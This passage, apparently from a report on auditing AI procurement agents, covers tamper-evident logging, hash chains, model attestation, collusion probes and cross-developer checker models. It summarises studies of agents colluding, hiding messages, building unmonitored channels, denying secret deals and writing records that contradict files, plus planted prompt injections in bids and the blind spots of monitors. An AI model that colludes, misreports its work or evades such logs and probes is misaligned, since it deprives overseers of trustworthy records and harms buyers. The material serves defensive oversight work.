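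According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, the same reform would spare businesses from collecting documents for each bid, because Diella would manage a virtual file on every company. Each file would be another setting to protect, since anyone able to alter it could make the company ineligible before a human or AI evaluator had seen its offer.

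## Recording the whole negotiation

Albania's prime minister has promised doubters that awards can be checked by hand, which requires a record of how each award was made. In the White Sands dispute, the government would not have had to correct its account to the court if there had been a log of who opened each AI report.

Besides a transcript of the messages, the record should contain enough for an outsider to work out what the agent knew, what instructions it had and which offers it turned down, without help from the hospital's staff or its software vendor.

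### What the log has to contain

| What the log holds | What an outsider can work out from it |
|---|---|
| All messages to and from sellers | Who offered what, and in which order |
| Documents received, as the original files | Whether a bid contained hidden instructions |
| Prompts, settings, criteria and weights | What the agent had instructions to do |
| Model name and version | Whether the vendor changed the model partway through |
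| Tool calls and their results | Which rival prices the agent looked up |
| Notes the agent carried over from earlier purchases | Whether it started with a favourite |
| Rejected offers | Whether the hospital could have paid less |
| Scores from every run | Whether someone reran the evaluation |
| Human approvals and exceptions | Who agreed, when, and on what information |

Companies often already have much of this information, but in different places. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot has steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To find out why, investigators need the model version, prompts and settings in use that day, and the names of those who approved them. In many companies, they would have to piece these together from configuration files, development tools and email threads.

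Ojewale and colleagues propose a single chronological record of both human decisions and technical events. For each approval or exception, it gives the person responsible, the reason and any conditions. An entry in the hospital's log might show that the head of purchasing let the agent skip the usual three quotes for one urgent order. If the hospital rents its agent, the vendor will hold many of these records, so the hospital should secure access to them in the contract.

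### The records human buyers keep

American contracting officers must document a negotiated price, usually in a price negotiation memorandum. FAR's *15.406-3 Documenting the negotiation* (2026), part of the main US procurement rulebook, lists eleven items to record, including the people who represented each side, the government's objective before the talks, its final position and the reasons for any significant difference between the two. The officer must also describe any directions from senior officials who would not normally have a say, if those directions significantly affected the deal. The Army's supplement, AFARS's *5115.406-3 Documenting the negotiation* (2025), calls for enough detail "to reconstruct actions and decisions".

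Some of this applies directly to software. The hospital should log its target price before its agent contacts a seller, because a target set afterwards can make any result look like a success. If someone edits the agent's instructions during a purchase, the hospital should record an explanation, just as it should for a phone call from a senior official.

The United Nations commission on trade law publishes a 2011 model procurement law that countries can adapt (UNCITRAL, 2018). Under this law, the buyer must keep a record of proceedings with 23 items, including the price and main terms of every offer, a summary of the evaluation, and the reasons for rejecting or excluding a bidder. The buyer must also preserve all documents relating to the purchase.

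Both sets of rules rely heavily on summaries that the buyer's own staff write. That is tolerable when investigators can question the staff afterwards, but investigators may be unable to question a model that negotiated a contract two years ago, because the vendor may have withdrawn it. In a note on possible changes to the model law, UNCITRAL (2026) reports suggestions to update the provisions on records and to add guidance on AI that covers disclosure, record-keeping and audits for bias. In July 2026 UNCITRAL decided to take up work on public procurement but did not announce what the new text would contain.

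### Why the agent should not write its own record

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gives a good reason not to rely on the memorandum if the hospital's purchasing agent writes it. Kozachek and Srivastava gave ten models the working files of four invented public services, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing and a city dividing up a budget, and compared what the models wrote with the records in those files.

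Under open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want", 1.4% of 1,800 runs ended with a file that contradicted the records, for example by giving a wrong budget figure. Only 305 runs produced any file, so the rate among those was about 8%. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote nearly all the contradicting files, in 13.3% of its runs. When told to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a contradicting file in 35% of 60 runs. It also tackled the pending decisions in the files more often than any other model.

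Another result is more relevant to memoranda. Kozachek and Srivastava asked the models for a short summary of the files in the directory. The models produced something in 86% of runs but opened the service's records in only half.

None of these models was negotiating, and newer ones have since replaced the two Claude versions. A single wrong figure was enough for a run to count as faulty, and the researchers did not test whether the errors favoured anyone. The study is therefore evidence of unreliable paperwork, not of capture. An agent with something to hide could produce even less reliable paperwork. Some agents in Zeng and Rudzicz's games, for example, denied having accepted a secret tool.

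It is safer to put a separate program between the agent and everything outside it. Each message or tool call goes through this program, which copies it into the log before passing it on. The agent cannot switch the program off or edit the copies. The agent may still write a summary, as long as the log labels it as the agent's own account.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version to show that companies can add such logging with few changes to their software. They did not test it against a dishonest insider. To protect privacy, their version stores hashes of the messages to and from the model, with at most a short preview of the text. A purchasing record needs the full text, because a hash can only be used to check a message that someone still has. The hospital can keep the text in a restricted store and the hashes in the log.

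### How a changed price comes to light

The program also has to make later changes detectable, so it calculates each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function whose hashes are always 64 characters long.

A much simpler rule, which anyone can check with a calculator, works in a similar way. Each entry's code is the remainder after multiplying the previous entry's code by 10, adding the new entry's price and dividing by 997. The first entry uses 0 as the previous code. Suppose the hospital has two equally good offers and its agent picks the more expensive one.

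| Entry | Code when written | Code if A's price becomes 45,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seller A offers 40,000 euros | 120 | 135 |
| 2. Seller B offers 44,000 euros | 335 | 485 |
| 3. The hospital awards the contract to B for 44,000 euros | 491 | 994 |

Someone who wants the award to look justified changes A's price to 45,000 euros. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 135 for the first entry, but the log has 120. If the forger replaces the 120 with 135, the second entry no longer fits, and correcting the second spoils the third. (The simple rule is easy to cheat, since a price of 40,997 euros also gives 120. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.)

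### Outside copies and the sellers' own logs

A forger who controls the whole log can replace all three codes. The log then ends in 994 and passes the auditor's check. Deleting the last few entries also leaves a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that repeating the calculation confirms that nobody has altered or cut the log. That is true against an insider with full control only if the auditor knows from somewhere else what the last hash should be.

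The hospital should therefore send its latest hash to someone who neither buys nor sells, such as its audit firm or a timestamping service. If the audit firm received the hash 491 on the day of the award, it will know that a log ending in 994 is a forgery. If the hospital sends its hashes at midnight, an insider can rewrite that day's entries before then, so the program should send one before it confirms each award. For the hospital's 2,000 awards a year, that comes to only 128,000 characters.

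An outside hash can reveal a change but cannot restore the original entry. The audit firm needs a copy of the log to do that, and the hospital can encrypt the copy. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest a ledger run by a neutral party when several organisations contribute entries.

Sellers have their own records of the negotiation, which the hospital can compare with its log. The logging program could answer each message with a numbered receipt that includes the current hash. Seller A would have proof that the hospital received its offer of 40,000 euros. The two sides need to compare only the messages they exchanged. Ojewale and colleagues propose a similar scheme for companies that build AI systems together, in which each company shares signed references to its log entries and keeps the contents private.

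The losing sellers' records are the most useful because a loser has a strong incentive to report that its offer is missing. If the agent was captured, the winner might leave messages out of its own log if they are also missing from the negotiation record.

### What nobody entered

Hashing protects only what is in the log. If the program never records A's offer, the log begins with B's, and its codes, 132 and 455, are both correct. A price agreed by telephone or a trial evaluation on another computer would also be missing from the log.

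The hospital can make omissions harder by blocking all of its agent's outside connections except the one through the logging program. It can also check the log against records that others keep independently. If the model provider's bill covers 50 evaluations of a tender and the log contains five, somebody has probably been rerunning the scores. Neither step would reveal a conversation between a seller and the administrator who sets the criteria.

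### Proving which model did the scoring

The log may include a model version, but the hospital usually has to trust the vendor that it is accurate. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a stronger check for research grants. A funding agency may want to hide its model and scoring guide so that applicants cannot tailor their text to them, but auditors still need to know that the agency used the ones it approved.

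In Bicakci's design, the model runs in a sealed area of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot look into. At the start, the processor hashes the software, model, scoring guide and prompt, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An independent verifier checks this result against approved hashes that the agency signed and published beforehand. After the evaluation, the sealed area issues a signed, timestamped bundle that ties the scores to the applicant's file. The verifier can then confirm, without seeing the model, that the approved model scored that file.

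To guard against prompt injection, the design has a program strip hidden text and invisible characters before the evaluation and list anything suspicious in a report that goes into the bundle. The bundle also contains hashes of the original file and the cleaned text, so an auditor can check whether the cleaning removed something it should have kept.

This check would expose an administrator who swapped a purchasing agent's model or prompt for a single tender, but not a scoring guide that has favoured one supplier from the start. Bicakci stresses that the check does not prove an evaluation fair. An agency that keeps its own list of approved hashes has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer that an independent body keep the list.

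The paper describes a design but does not measure its cost. Bicakci suggests a lighter version for small grants and the full one for large programmes. The hospital could divide its purchases in the same way, since its average award of 40,000 euros hardly justifies special hardware. The hospital would also need a vendor willing to run the model in a sealed area.

### How long to keep the log

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets minimum periods for keeping logs, but they probably do not cover the hospital's agent. Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. According to the appliedAI Institute, Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use such systems.

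Neither duty applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the online text of *Article 19*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of Annex III uses. Buying surgical gloves fits none of these, though an agent that selects freelance workers might fall under employment.

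The hospital should keep each log until the contract has ended and the deadline for legal claims has passed. Six months would be too short, because the contract may change two years after the award, and an auditor would then want to see what the supplier promised at the start.

### Secrecy, publication and collusion

A complete log contains every seller's prices and the hospital's own price limit, so the hospital cannot simply publish it. The UNCITRAL model law makes negotiations confidential unless the other party consents or a law or court requires disclosure. After the award, the model law lets anyone ask for the names of the bidders and the contract price. Bidders may also ask for the price and main terms of every offer and a summary of the evaluation. Unless a court orders otherwise, the buyer must withhold anything that would harm sellers' legitimate commercial interests or "impede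 fair competition".

Openness can reduce competition by helping sellers enforce a bid-rigging agreement. The members of a cartel have agreed to bid high, but any of them could win a contract by secretly bidding a little less. If the buyer publishes every offer in detail, the others can see who broke the agreement, on which item and by how much, and can punish that firm in the next tender. AI agents could run this check on every tender within minutes of publication.

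The experimental evidence on AI sellers indirectly supports the same conclusion. In Keppo and colleagues' simulated market, collusion weakened when one seller had less access to its rival's past prices. Sellers could also use published transcripts to study how the hospital's agent bargains and when it concedes. If that raised the prices the hospital pays by 1%, the hospital would lose 800,000 euros a year, more than three times its loss from capture.

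But if the records are secret, losing bidders and journalists cannot use them to spot a favoured supplier. UNCITRAL describes a worldwide movement towards open contracting, in which buyers publish procurement data in standard formats. The hospital could reasonably publish the winner, the price, the criteria and the final hash of the log, and reserve the full log for auditors and courts. The hash would not reveal the log's contents to competitors, but a losing bidder who went to court could use it to confirm that the hospital had handed over the log as it stood on the day of the award. Where the same few firms bid every time, the hospital should also delay telling losers what the others offered, until the next tender has closed if the law allows.

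## What a complete transcript can and cannot prove

Suppose the hospital group has a complete, unaltered log of every message, and an auditor reads the transcript of one negotiation to find out whether the agent served the seller. The transcript may prove that the agent did, but it can almost never prove that the agent did not.

### What the messages can prove

When misconduct takes place entirely in messages, a complete transcript records all of it. For example, if a seller offers to sign today provided the agent overlooks a missing delivery record, and the agent agrees, the transcript contains the whole deal. Agents can be surprisingly open about misconduct. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, three buyer agents and three seller agents traded over eight rounds. Their prompts included instructions for sending messages and the option to stay silent, but the agents formed cartels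 in messages that anyone with the transcript could read.

A leaked price limit is just as easy to prove. If the hospital's limit is 45,000 euros and its agent gives that figure to the seller, the auditor needs only the message and the agent's price setting. The log can also prove that the agent ignored an instruction, for example if it was told to get three quotes and the log contains only one. Saved copies of the documents the agent read can prove manipulation. *Agentic AI*, a note from the law firm Linklaters (Prompers, Ford and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a supplier whose website contains hidden text asking visiting agents to favour its products.

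In each case, the transcript proves what happened but not why. The agent may have leaked its limit because of a side deal, a clever question or a mistake.

### How capture stays out of the messages

Two agents can coordinate through what each expects of the other. Suppose the seller's agent has learned from past tenders that the hospital's agent usually accepts a second offer, and the hospital's agent has learned that this seller signs quickly when its second offer is accepted. Both act on these expectations, and the hospital overpays even though neither agent proposed the arrangement. When competing sellers coordinate this way, lawyers call it tacit collusion.

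A transcript also may not show whether an agent is disloyal or just a weak negotiator. An honest agent with a poor sense of the market could write "We can accept 44,000 euros if you deliver by Friday," and so could a captured one. The log may include the agent's written reasoning, which might help tell them apart, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

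A preference can affect a purchase before the first message is sent. If an administrator has removed a rival from the supplier list, the negotiation with the remaining seller may still be faultless. An experiment in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) suggests that agents can act on a biased instruction without conferring in private. The experiment simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. Some of the agents had secret instructions to steer the vote towards the worse option. When these agents could confer in private, all of them voted for that option in 41% of runs. When each believed it was acting alone and had no private channel, all of them did so in 43% of runs.

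Finally, the log omits anything said outside the recorded channel, such as in a telephone call, and AI agents may create unrecorded channels of their own. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which agents confined to isolated test environments exploited a software weakness to build unmonitored channels, then used them to coordinate attacks on outsiders.

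Mohsin and Rahman measured how much evidence of collusion remains when the record omits the colluders' private channel. A model labelled which option each public message supported, and a classifier looked for collusion in the pattern of every agent's position over the four rounds. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent groups, the classifier detected 5% of attempts. On a second task, reviewing computer code, it detected 36%. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder had publicly argued for the worse option before the vote. Most of those attempts failed, and only 19% of successful committee attempts lacked such public arguments, so successful collusion seems to leave more traces than failed collusion.

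### What a clean transcript is worth

Bayes' rule tells us how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose suspicious passages appear in 60% of captured negotiations and 5% of honest ones. Both rates are invented, as is the 3% rate of capture. At these rates, the hospital's 2,000 awards divide as follows.

| | Captured | Honest | Total | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious passage | 36 | 97 | 133 | 27% |
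| Clean transcript | 24 | 1,843 | 1,867 | 1.3% |
| All awards | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 | 3% |

A suspicious passage in the transcript raises the probability that an award was captured from 3% to about 27%, so almost three in four flagged awards are honest. A clean transcript lowers the probability only to 1.3%. The 24 captured awards with clean transcripts cost the hospital 96,000 euros a year.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

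odds after the evidence = odds before × (how often captured awards show it ÷ how often honest awards show it).

Before anyone reads a transcript, the odds of capture are 3 to 97. Finding a suspicious passage multiplies those odds by 60/5, or 12, and finding none multiplies them by 40/95, or about 0.42.

If captured and honest negotiations look equally clean, the multiplier is 1 and the probability of capture stays at 3%. Even a better auditor could not change that, because there is no difference to find. A real hospital would probably face a mixture. Suppose half of its 60 captured awards leave the usual traces and the other half look exactly like honest ones. The chance of capture is then 17% if the transcript is flagged and still 2.2% if it is clean.

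Several clean transcripts in a row can mislead an auditor. Suppose the hospital suspects a lasting arrangement with one seller, and five negotiations with that seller all look clean. Multiplying by 0.42 five times reduces the probability of an arrangement from 3% to 0.04%, but this treats each transcript as independent evidence. If the arrangement works through a silent preference, the fifth clean transcript is as uninformative as the first, and the auditor's increased confidence is unjustified.

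### Comparing words with results

An auditor can also measure how much the agents' choices worsened the result. The *COLOSSEUM* framework (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) separately measured what agents said and the results of their choices, in teams that were supposed to share a goal. The agents arranged patient transfers between hospitals, divided up software tasks or scheduled meetings. The researchers knew the value of every combination of choices, so they could calculate how far a team fell short of the best result, which they call regret.

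They also calculated who bore the loss. If two suspected colluders end up 2 points below their best possible result, and the other agents end up an average of 5 points below theirs, the pair has a 3-point advantage. Separately, a judge model scored the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. Combining the two measures gives four possible findings.

| | No gain for the pair | Gain for the pair |
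|---|---|---|
| Messages look collusive | Collusion only talked about | Collusion carried out openly |
| Messages look clean | No sign of collusion | Hidden collusion, or chance |

The researchers gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to misuse it, and ran this test with 19 models. The pair gained an advantage with 11 of the models, but its messages became clearly more collusive with only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, both counts rose to 15.

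The 11 models are weaker evidence of hidden collusion than they may seem, because any gain above zero counted and chance alone would produce one in about half the models. The 15 models are much harder to attribute to chance. Across the 19 models, the judge's score was almost unrelated to the pair's advantage. Some agents planned to collude and then mostly chose honest actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An auditor who read only the messages would accuse those agents of causing a loss that never occurred.

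Joint value also doesn't show when one party gains at another's expense. In the hospital simulation, some groups had instructions to benefit themselves while leaving the total unchanged. When such a group included the agent that controlled shared resources, the team's total shortfall stayed close to normal. An overcharge in procurement likewise leaves joint value unchanged, because the seller gains the 4,000 euros that the hospital loses. The hospital therefore has to measure its own loss.

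Measuring the loss is harder outside a simulation. Nakamura and colleagues knew the value of each choice and which agents might be colluding. The hospital has only the rejected offers in its log, which rarely show that a seller asking 44,000 euros would have accepted 40,000. Any loss it does measure could also come from ordinary error rather than capture.

### Reading the model instead of its messages

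Another approach is to look inside the model. As a language model writes, it computes internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in them, such as one that appears when a model is lying. Rose and colleagues created a benchmark, NARCBench, to test whether probes can recognise collusion.

The researchers trained the probes on 50 committee scenarios in which four agents voted. Each scenario ran once with honest agents and once with two colluders. The probe scored every agent, and the researchers combined the scores in several ways, such as taking the highest or comparing the top two with the other two. They then tested the probes on tasks that were not in the training data, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best method caught 38% of the colluding groups. Models can also hide information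 in ordinary-looking messages. On a test of this, the best method separated colluding from honest runs almost perfectly, while a model reading the transcripts caught 11 of 20.

The colluders in NARCBench were following instructions. Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on agents that had drifted into collusion on their own, by approving each other's work without the evidence the rules required. Three of the five probing methods did no better than chance. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds, but agents mentioned it in their stated reasons or later reflections in only two. Rose and colleagues point out that some of these cases may have been poor judgement rather than deliberate collusion.

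In other runs of the same kind of task, Mohsin and Rahman's probe also did no better than chance, but a simple word-counting classifier did well because the agents had discussed their collusion openly in the chat. The apparent contradiction with the earlier finding is resolved if agents strike a deal in their messages and leave it out of their explanations. An auditor short of time should therefore read the messages before the explanations.

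Mohsin and Rahman also raise a more basic problem. In NARCBench, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When they added agents that received the instruction but refused to follow it, a probe built using NARCBench's method could not tell them from real colluders. A probe trained to separate the two groups did so perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from what the model read (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They were more successful at isolating the decision to collude when they trained a probe on agents that had freely chosen to join or refuse. That probe caught 45% of attempts with 1% false alarms.

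A probe that detects secret instructions would still be valuable to a hospital, because someone may have planted one. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into a model, without mentioning collusion in its prompt. The probe that relied mainly on instructions flagged every group containing such agents, but it also flagged 21% to 28% of the groups without them, so it would need a new threshold before use.

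Access is the larger obstacle. The method needs the activations of every agent, and Rose and colleagues used four open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. A hospital that rents a commercial model sees only the text, although the developer could run a probe on its behalf. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) found that colluding pairs shared an internal signal with each other and with no other agent. To find such a signal between a buyer and a seller, an auditor would need activations from both agents, and the seller is unlikely to hand over its agent's.

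The next table applies the measured detection rates to the hospital's 3% rate of capture.

| Method | Colluders caught | False alarms | Chance of capture if flagged | Chance if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented transcript reader | 60% | 5% | 27% | 1.3% |
| Committee messages, Mohsin and Rahman | 5% | 1% | 13% | 2.9% |
| Probe on new tasks, Rose and colleagues | 38% | 1% | 54% | 1.9% |
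| Probe trained on free choices, Mohsin and Rahman | 45% | 1% | 58% | 1.7% |

None of these experiments involved a purchase, so the percentages are only a rough guide. A flag from either probe is a good reason to investigate, but an award that passes could still easily be a captured one.

### What competition law accepts as an agreement

Competition authorities have faced a version of this problem for decades, because rivals can raise prices together without leaving a written agreement. As Prompers and colleagues explain, parallel conduct is not unlawful in itself. British law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", which are looser forms of coordination between firms. *AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a simple case from 2016 in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other and used pricing software to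 carry out the agreement. The software did not change how the law applied, because the sellers had already made a deal.

Firms can also break the law by exchanging sensitive information through a third party, such as a shared supplier of pricing software. Where no agreement or concerted practice exists, the CMA can open a market investigation and may be able to remedy the harm without proving that the firms had any common understanding.

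American scholars have mostly concluded that tacit collusion by algorithms escapes antitrust law because it involves no agreement. Sethi (2026) disputes this in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, arguing that the assumptions behind tolerating tacit collusion between companies do not hold when algorithms do it. Sethi's view gets some support from a recent case in which the US Justice Department accused the software company RealPage of coordinating landlords' rents. As FBT Gibbons interprets the case in *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*, the department did not need to prove an explicit agreement among the landlords because it treated the software as the coordinating mechanism. However, the case settled, so it is weak evidence of what a court would accept.

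A company cannot escape liability by blaming its software. Prompers and colleagues quote European Commission guidelines that compare an algorithm to an employee working under the company's direction. They expect enforcers to ask whether the company could have predicted or prevented the conduct. Records of settings, tests and warnings could therefore matter as much in court as the messages.

Antitrust law is poorly suited to capture because it prohibits agreements that restrict competition, whereas a buyer and a seller are supposed to reach an agreement. Affonso adds that when a platform and its sellers exploit a shopping agent, the harm comes from aligned incentives, and antitrust authorities have no agreement to find. Other evidence may also be scarce. Authorities can study sellers' public prices, but PYMNTS describes the concern that agents bargaining in private could reach cartel-like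 outcomes without leaving any trace.

The hospital would probably do better to rely on its contracts. These could forbid sellers from planting instructions for its agent or asking for the agent's price limit, and require them to repay any resulting overcharge. A transcript can prove that a seller broke such a clause, and the hospital would not have to show that two pieces of software reached an understanding.

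### Replaying the negotiation

A replay can show whether the agent would have made the same concession to a different seller. The hospital restores the negotiation to the moment before the doubtful decision, changes one thing and lets the agent decide again.

*Sticky Collusion* demonstrates the method on pairs of agents that checked each other's code. Each agent had to see the complete log of its partner's work before approving that work, but the message limit made this impossible, so an honest agent had to reject everything. Once a pair had approved each other's work twice, the experiment saved the pair's history and resumed it under different conditions. The experiment covered 45 histories from three recent models.

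In one version of the experiment, the rewards stopped and one agent lost its memory. The agent that kept its memory still approved unverified work in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model, while the other agent never did. When both agents lost their memories, the collusion ended. Deleting only part of the memory usually didn't end it, although GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding once its past chat was deleted. No transcript could have shown which agent's memory kept the collusion going, or which part of that memory was responsible.

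The hospital could make similar changes to a purchase.

| Change in the replay | Likely cause if the concession disappears |
|---|---|
| A rival's name on the same messages | A preference for the seller |
| No notes from earlier purchases | Past dealings with the seller |
| One of the seller's messages removed | Manipulation or an offer in that message |
| Settings from before the latest edit | The edit |
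| A different model | A weakness or preference of the original model |

This helps investigators judge the agent that accepts 44,000 euros for no obvious reason. A weak negotiator should concede to a rival as readily as to the favoured seller, while a captured one should not. Removing a message also comes close to testing for collusion under the strictest definition that Rose and colleagues consider, in which an agent colludes only if it would have acted differently without the communication. They used a looser definition because investigators cannot always rerun events.

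Agents vary from run to run, so one replay proves little. If the agent gives way in 16 of 20 replays under the real seller's name and 4 of 20 under a rival's, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Smaller differences need more replays to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 60% from one of 50%, the hospital would need about 390 replays of each version. That is feasible for one disputed contract, since each replay takes only computing time.

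Replaying a negotiation is difficult mainly because the seller's recorded replies fit only what the hospital's agent originally wrote. If the agent writes something new, another model has to play the seller, and the result depends on how well it does so. Replaying a single decision is therefore safer than replaying a whole negotiation. The hospital also needs the original model, which the vendor may no longer offer. A replay can show that the agent favors one seller, but not whether anyone intended this. The hospital can supplement replays with tests of prices across many awards.

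### What transcripts do to the people involved

A salesperson who wants a favour from the hospital's agent may hesitate to ask for it in writing. Suppose the hospital investigates all 133 flagged awards and proves capture in half of the 36 that are genuine cases. It then detects 18 of its 60 captured awards, or 30%, compared with the 2.5% assumed earlier. The penalty needed to deter a seller from an overcharge of 4,000 euros drops from 160,000 euros to about 13,300, an amount that an ordinary contract claim could recover.

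Sellers would adapt by keeping incriminating words out of their messages, so the detection rate would fall over time. But a seller who cannot risk making the agent an offer in writing may have to recruit an administrator, who can confess or go to prison.

Recording deters the software less reliably. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the secret channel significantly reduced collusion. In *Sticky Collusion*, a penalty and an audit message that named the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate from 83% to 19%, but the other two models' rates fell from 100% to only 82% and 86%. *Oversight is Not Compliance*, by Anto and Vazquez, tested three kinds of oversight on agents that set prices: passive logging, a request to revise the price, and a veto. The best method depended on the model, and GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three.

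Transcripts also save investigators time. Of every 100 flagged awards in the example, 27 are captured, compared with 3 of every 100 chosen at random. If a losing bidder complains that the agent ignored its offer, the hospital or a court can check within minutes. The hospital would still need another way to find the 24 captured awards with clean transcripts.

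## Checker models from other developers

A checker model reviews a purchase after the purchasing agent has picked a winner and before the hospital group signs. It can look for capture in the full log of all 2,000 awards, including the scores and rejected offers that a transcript leaves out. The group would buy the checker from a different developer, hoping that it does not share the agent's weaknesses. However, researchers have found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

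### What to ask the checker

The checker should receive the specification, the criteria, every offer and the transcript, but not the agent's reasons for its choice, because a captured agent could write a justification that persuades the checker too. The checker scores the offers itself in a new session, and a program compares its ranking with the agent's.

The checker also needs information that the agent's settings did not influence. If an administrator has changed the criteria to favour one seller unfairly, a checker that applies the same criteria will confirm the result. The hospital can give the checker the criteria and prices from earlier purchases of the same kind and ask whether they would change the winner.

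Checker models may answer broad questions, such as whether an award is sound, far too generously. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) used the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public tenders. Three models each wrote a judgment on the exam's case. The official examiners marked the judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o was then given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and marked the same judgments.

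| Author of the judgment | Examiners' mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

Most of the gap came from the legal substance. The examiners gave all three judgments 0 out of 30 for the use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28. Self-preference does not explain this, since GPT-4o gave its highest mark to a competitor's model. The judgments simply looked professional, and even the examiners were impressed at first glance.

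Three judgments and one old grader are weak evidence, and newer models may well mark better. But models did well on narrow factual questions in the same study. GPT-4.1 extracted details such as filing dates and fees from 101 earlier cases with about 98% accuracy. The hospital should therefore ask its checker narrow questions, such as whether the agent rejected a cheaper offer that met every requirement, or which passage of the bid supports a particular quality mark.

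### When two checkers miss the same award

Suppose, for illustration, that a checker misses 20% of captured awards and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It would miss 12 of the hospital's 60 captured awards. A second checker can help only with those 12, so its value depends on how many of them it also misses.

If each of two checkers misses a share p of captured awards, and their misses have correlation r, the share that both miss is

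p² + r p(1 − p).

The first term is what chance alone would produce, and the second is the excess from shared weaknesses. With p = 20%, both checkers miss 4% of captured awards at r = 0 (2.4 of the 60) and 12% at r = 0.5 (7.2 of the 60). The same arithmetic applies to a purchasing agent and a single checker when a seller's trick has to fool both.

The hospital must also decide how many flags should stop an award. The next table assumes that false alarms are as correlated as misses.

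| Rule | Captured awards that pass, r = 0 | Captured awards that pass, r = 0.5 | Honest awards flagged, r = 0 | Honest awards flagged, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 12 | 12 | 97 | 97 |
| Two checkers, one flag is enough | 2.4 | 7.2 | 189 | 143 |
| Two checkers, both must flag | 21.6 | 16.8 | 5 | 51 |

One checker's flag should be enough to refer an award to an employee, but blocking an award should require flags from both checkers. Suppose the employee spends 100 euros' worth of time on each referral and always recognises capture. At r = 0.5, overcharges and false alarms then cost about 43,000 euros a year if one flag triggers a referral and 72,000 if both checkers must agree. If flags block awards instead, and each wrongful block costs 1,000 euros in delays, the annual cost is 172,000 euros when one flag is enough and 118,000 when both are required.

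Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this kind of reasoning on 174,384 votes by 28 models, which approved or rejected items such as factual claims and computer programs. A simple majority vote produced an average loss of 60.3 on their scale. Setting the required number of approvals according to how harmful each kind of mistake is cut the loss to 52.5, and also allowing for correlated errors cut it only to 50.8. A hospital that cannot estimate r can still get most of the benefit by basing the required number of approvals on the harm from each kind of mistake.

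Giving the checker the power to block awards would also give sellers a reason to target it. Someone who controlled it could block every rival's award until the favoured seller won. For the same reason, the checker should never name a replacement winner.

In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe two systems that each ran a pair of separately written programs and had a safe state to fall back on if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement disconnected the computer control of the slats and flaps, and backup procedures let the crew land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. If the hospital's models disagree, it can usually wait a week for a scanner, but it may need to keep buying surgical gloves from its current supplier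 while an employee decides.

Some disagreements arise only because one checker is stricter than another. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22% of pass-or-fail verdicts, and Gemini appeared to be the strictest of the three judges. At a 22% disagreement rate, the hospital would refer about 440 awards a year. It can avoid many of these referrals by using past purchases to adjust the checkers until they all flag a similar share.

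### Measuring how alike two models are

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

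A model gives each possible answer to a question a probability. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same answer if each drew one at random using its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, either because both are right or because both happen to pick the same wrong answer. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree.

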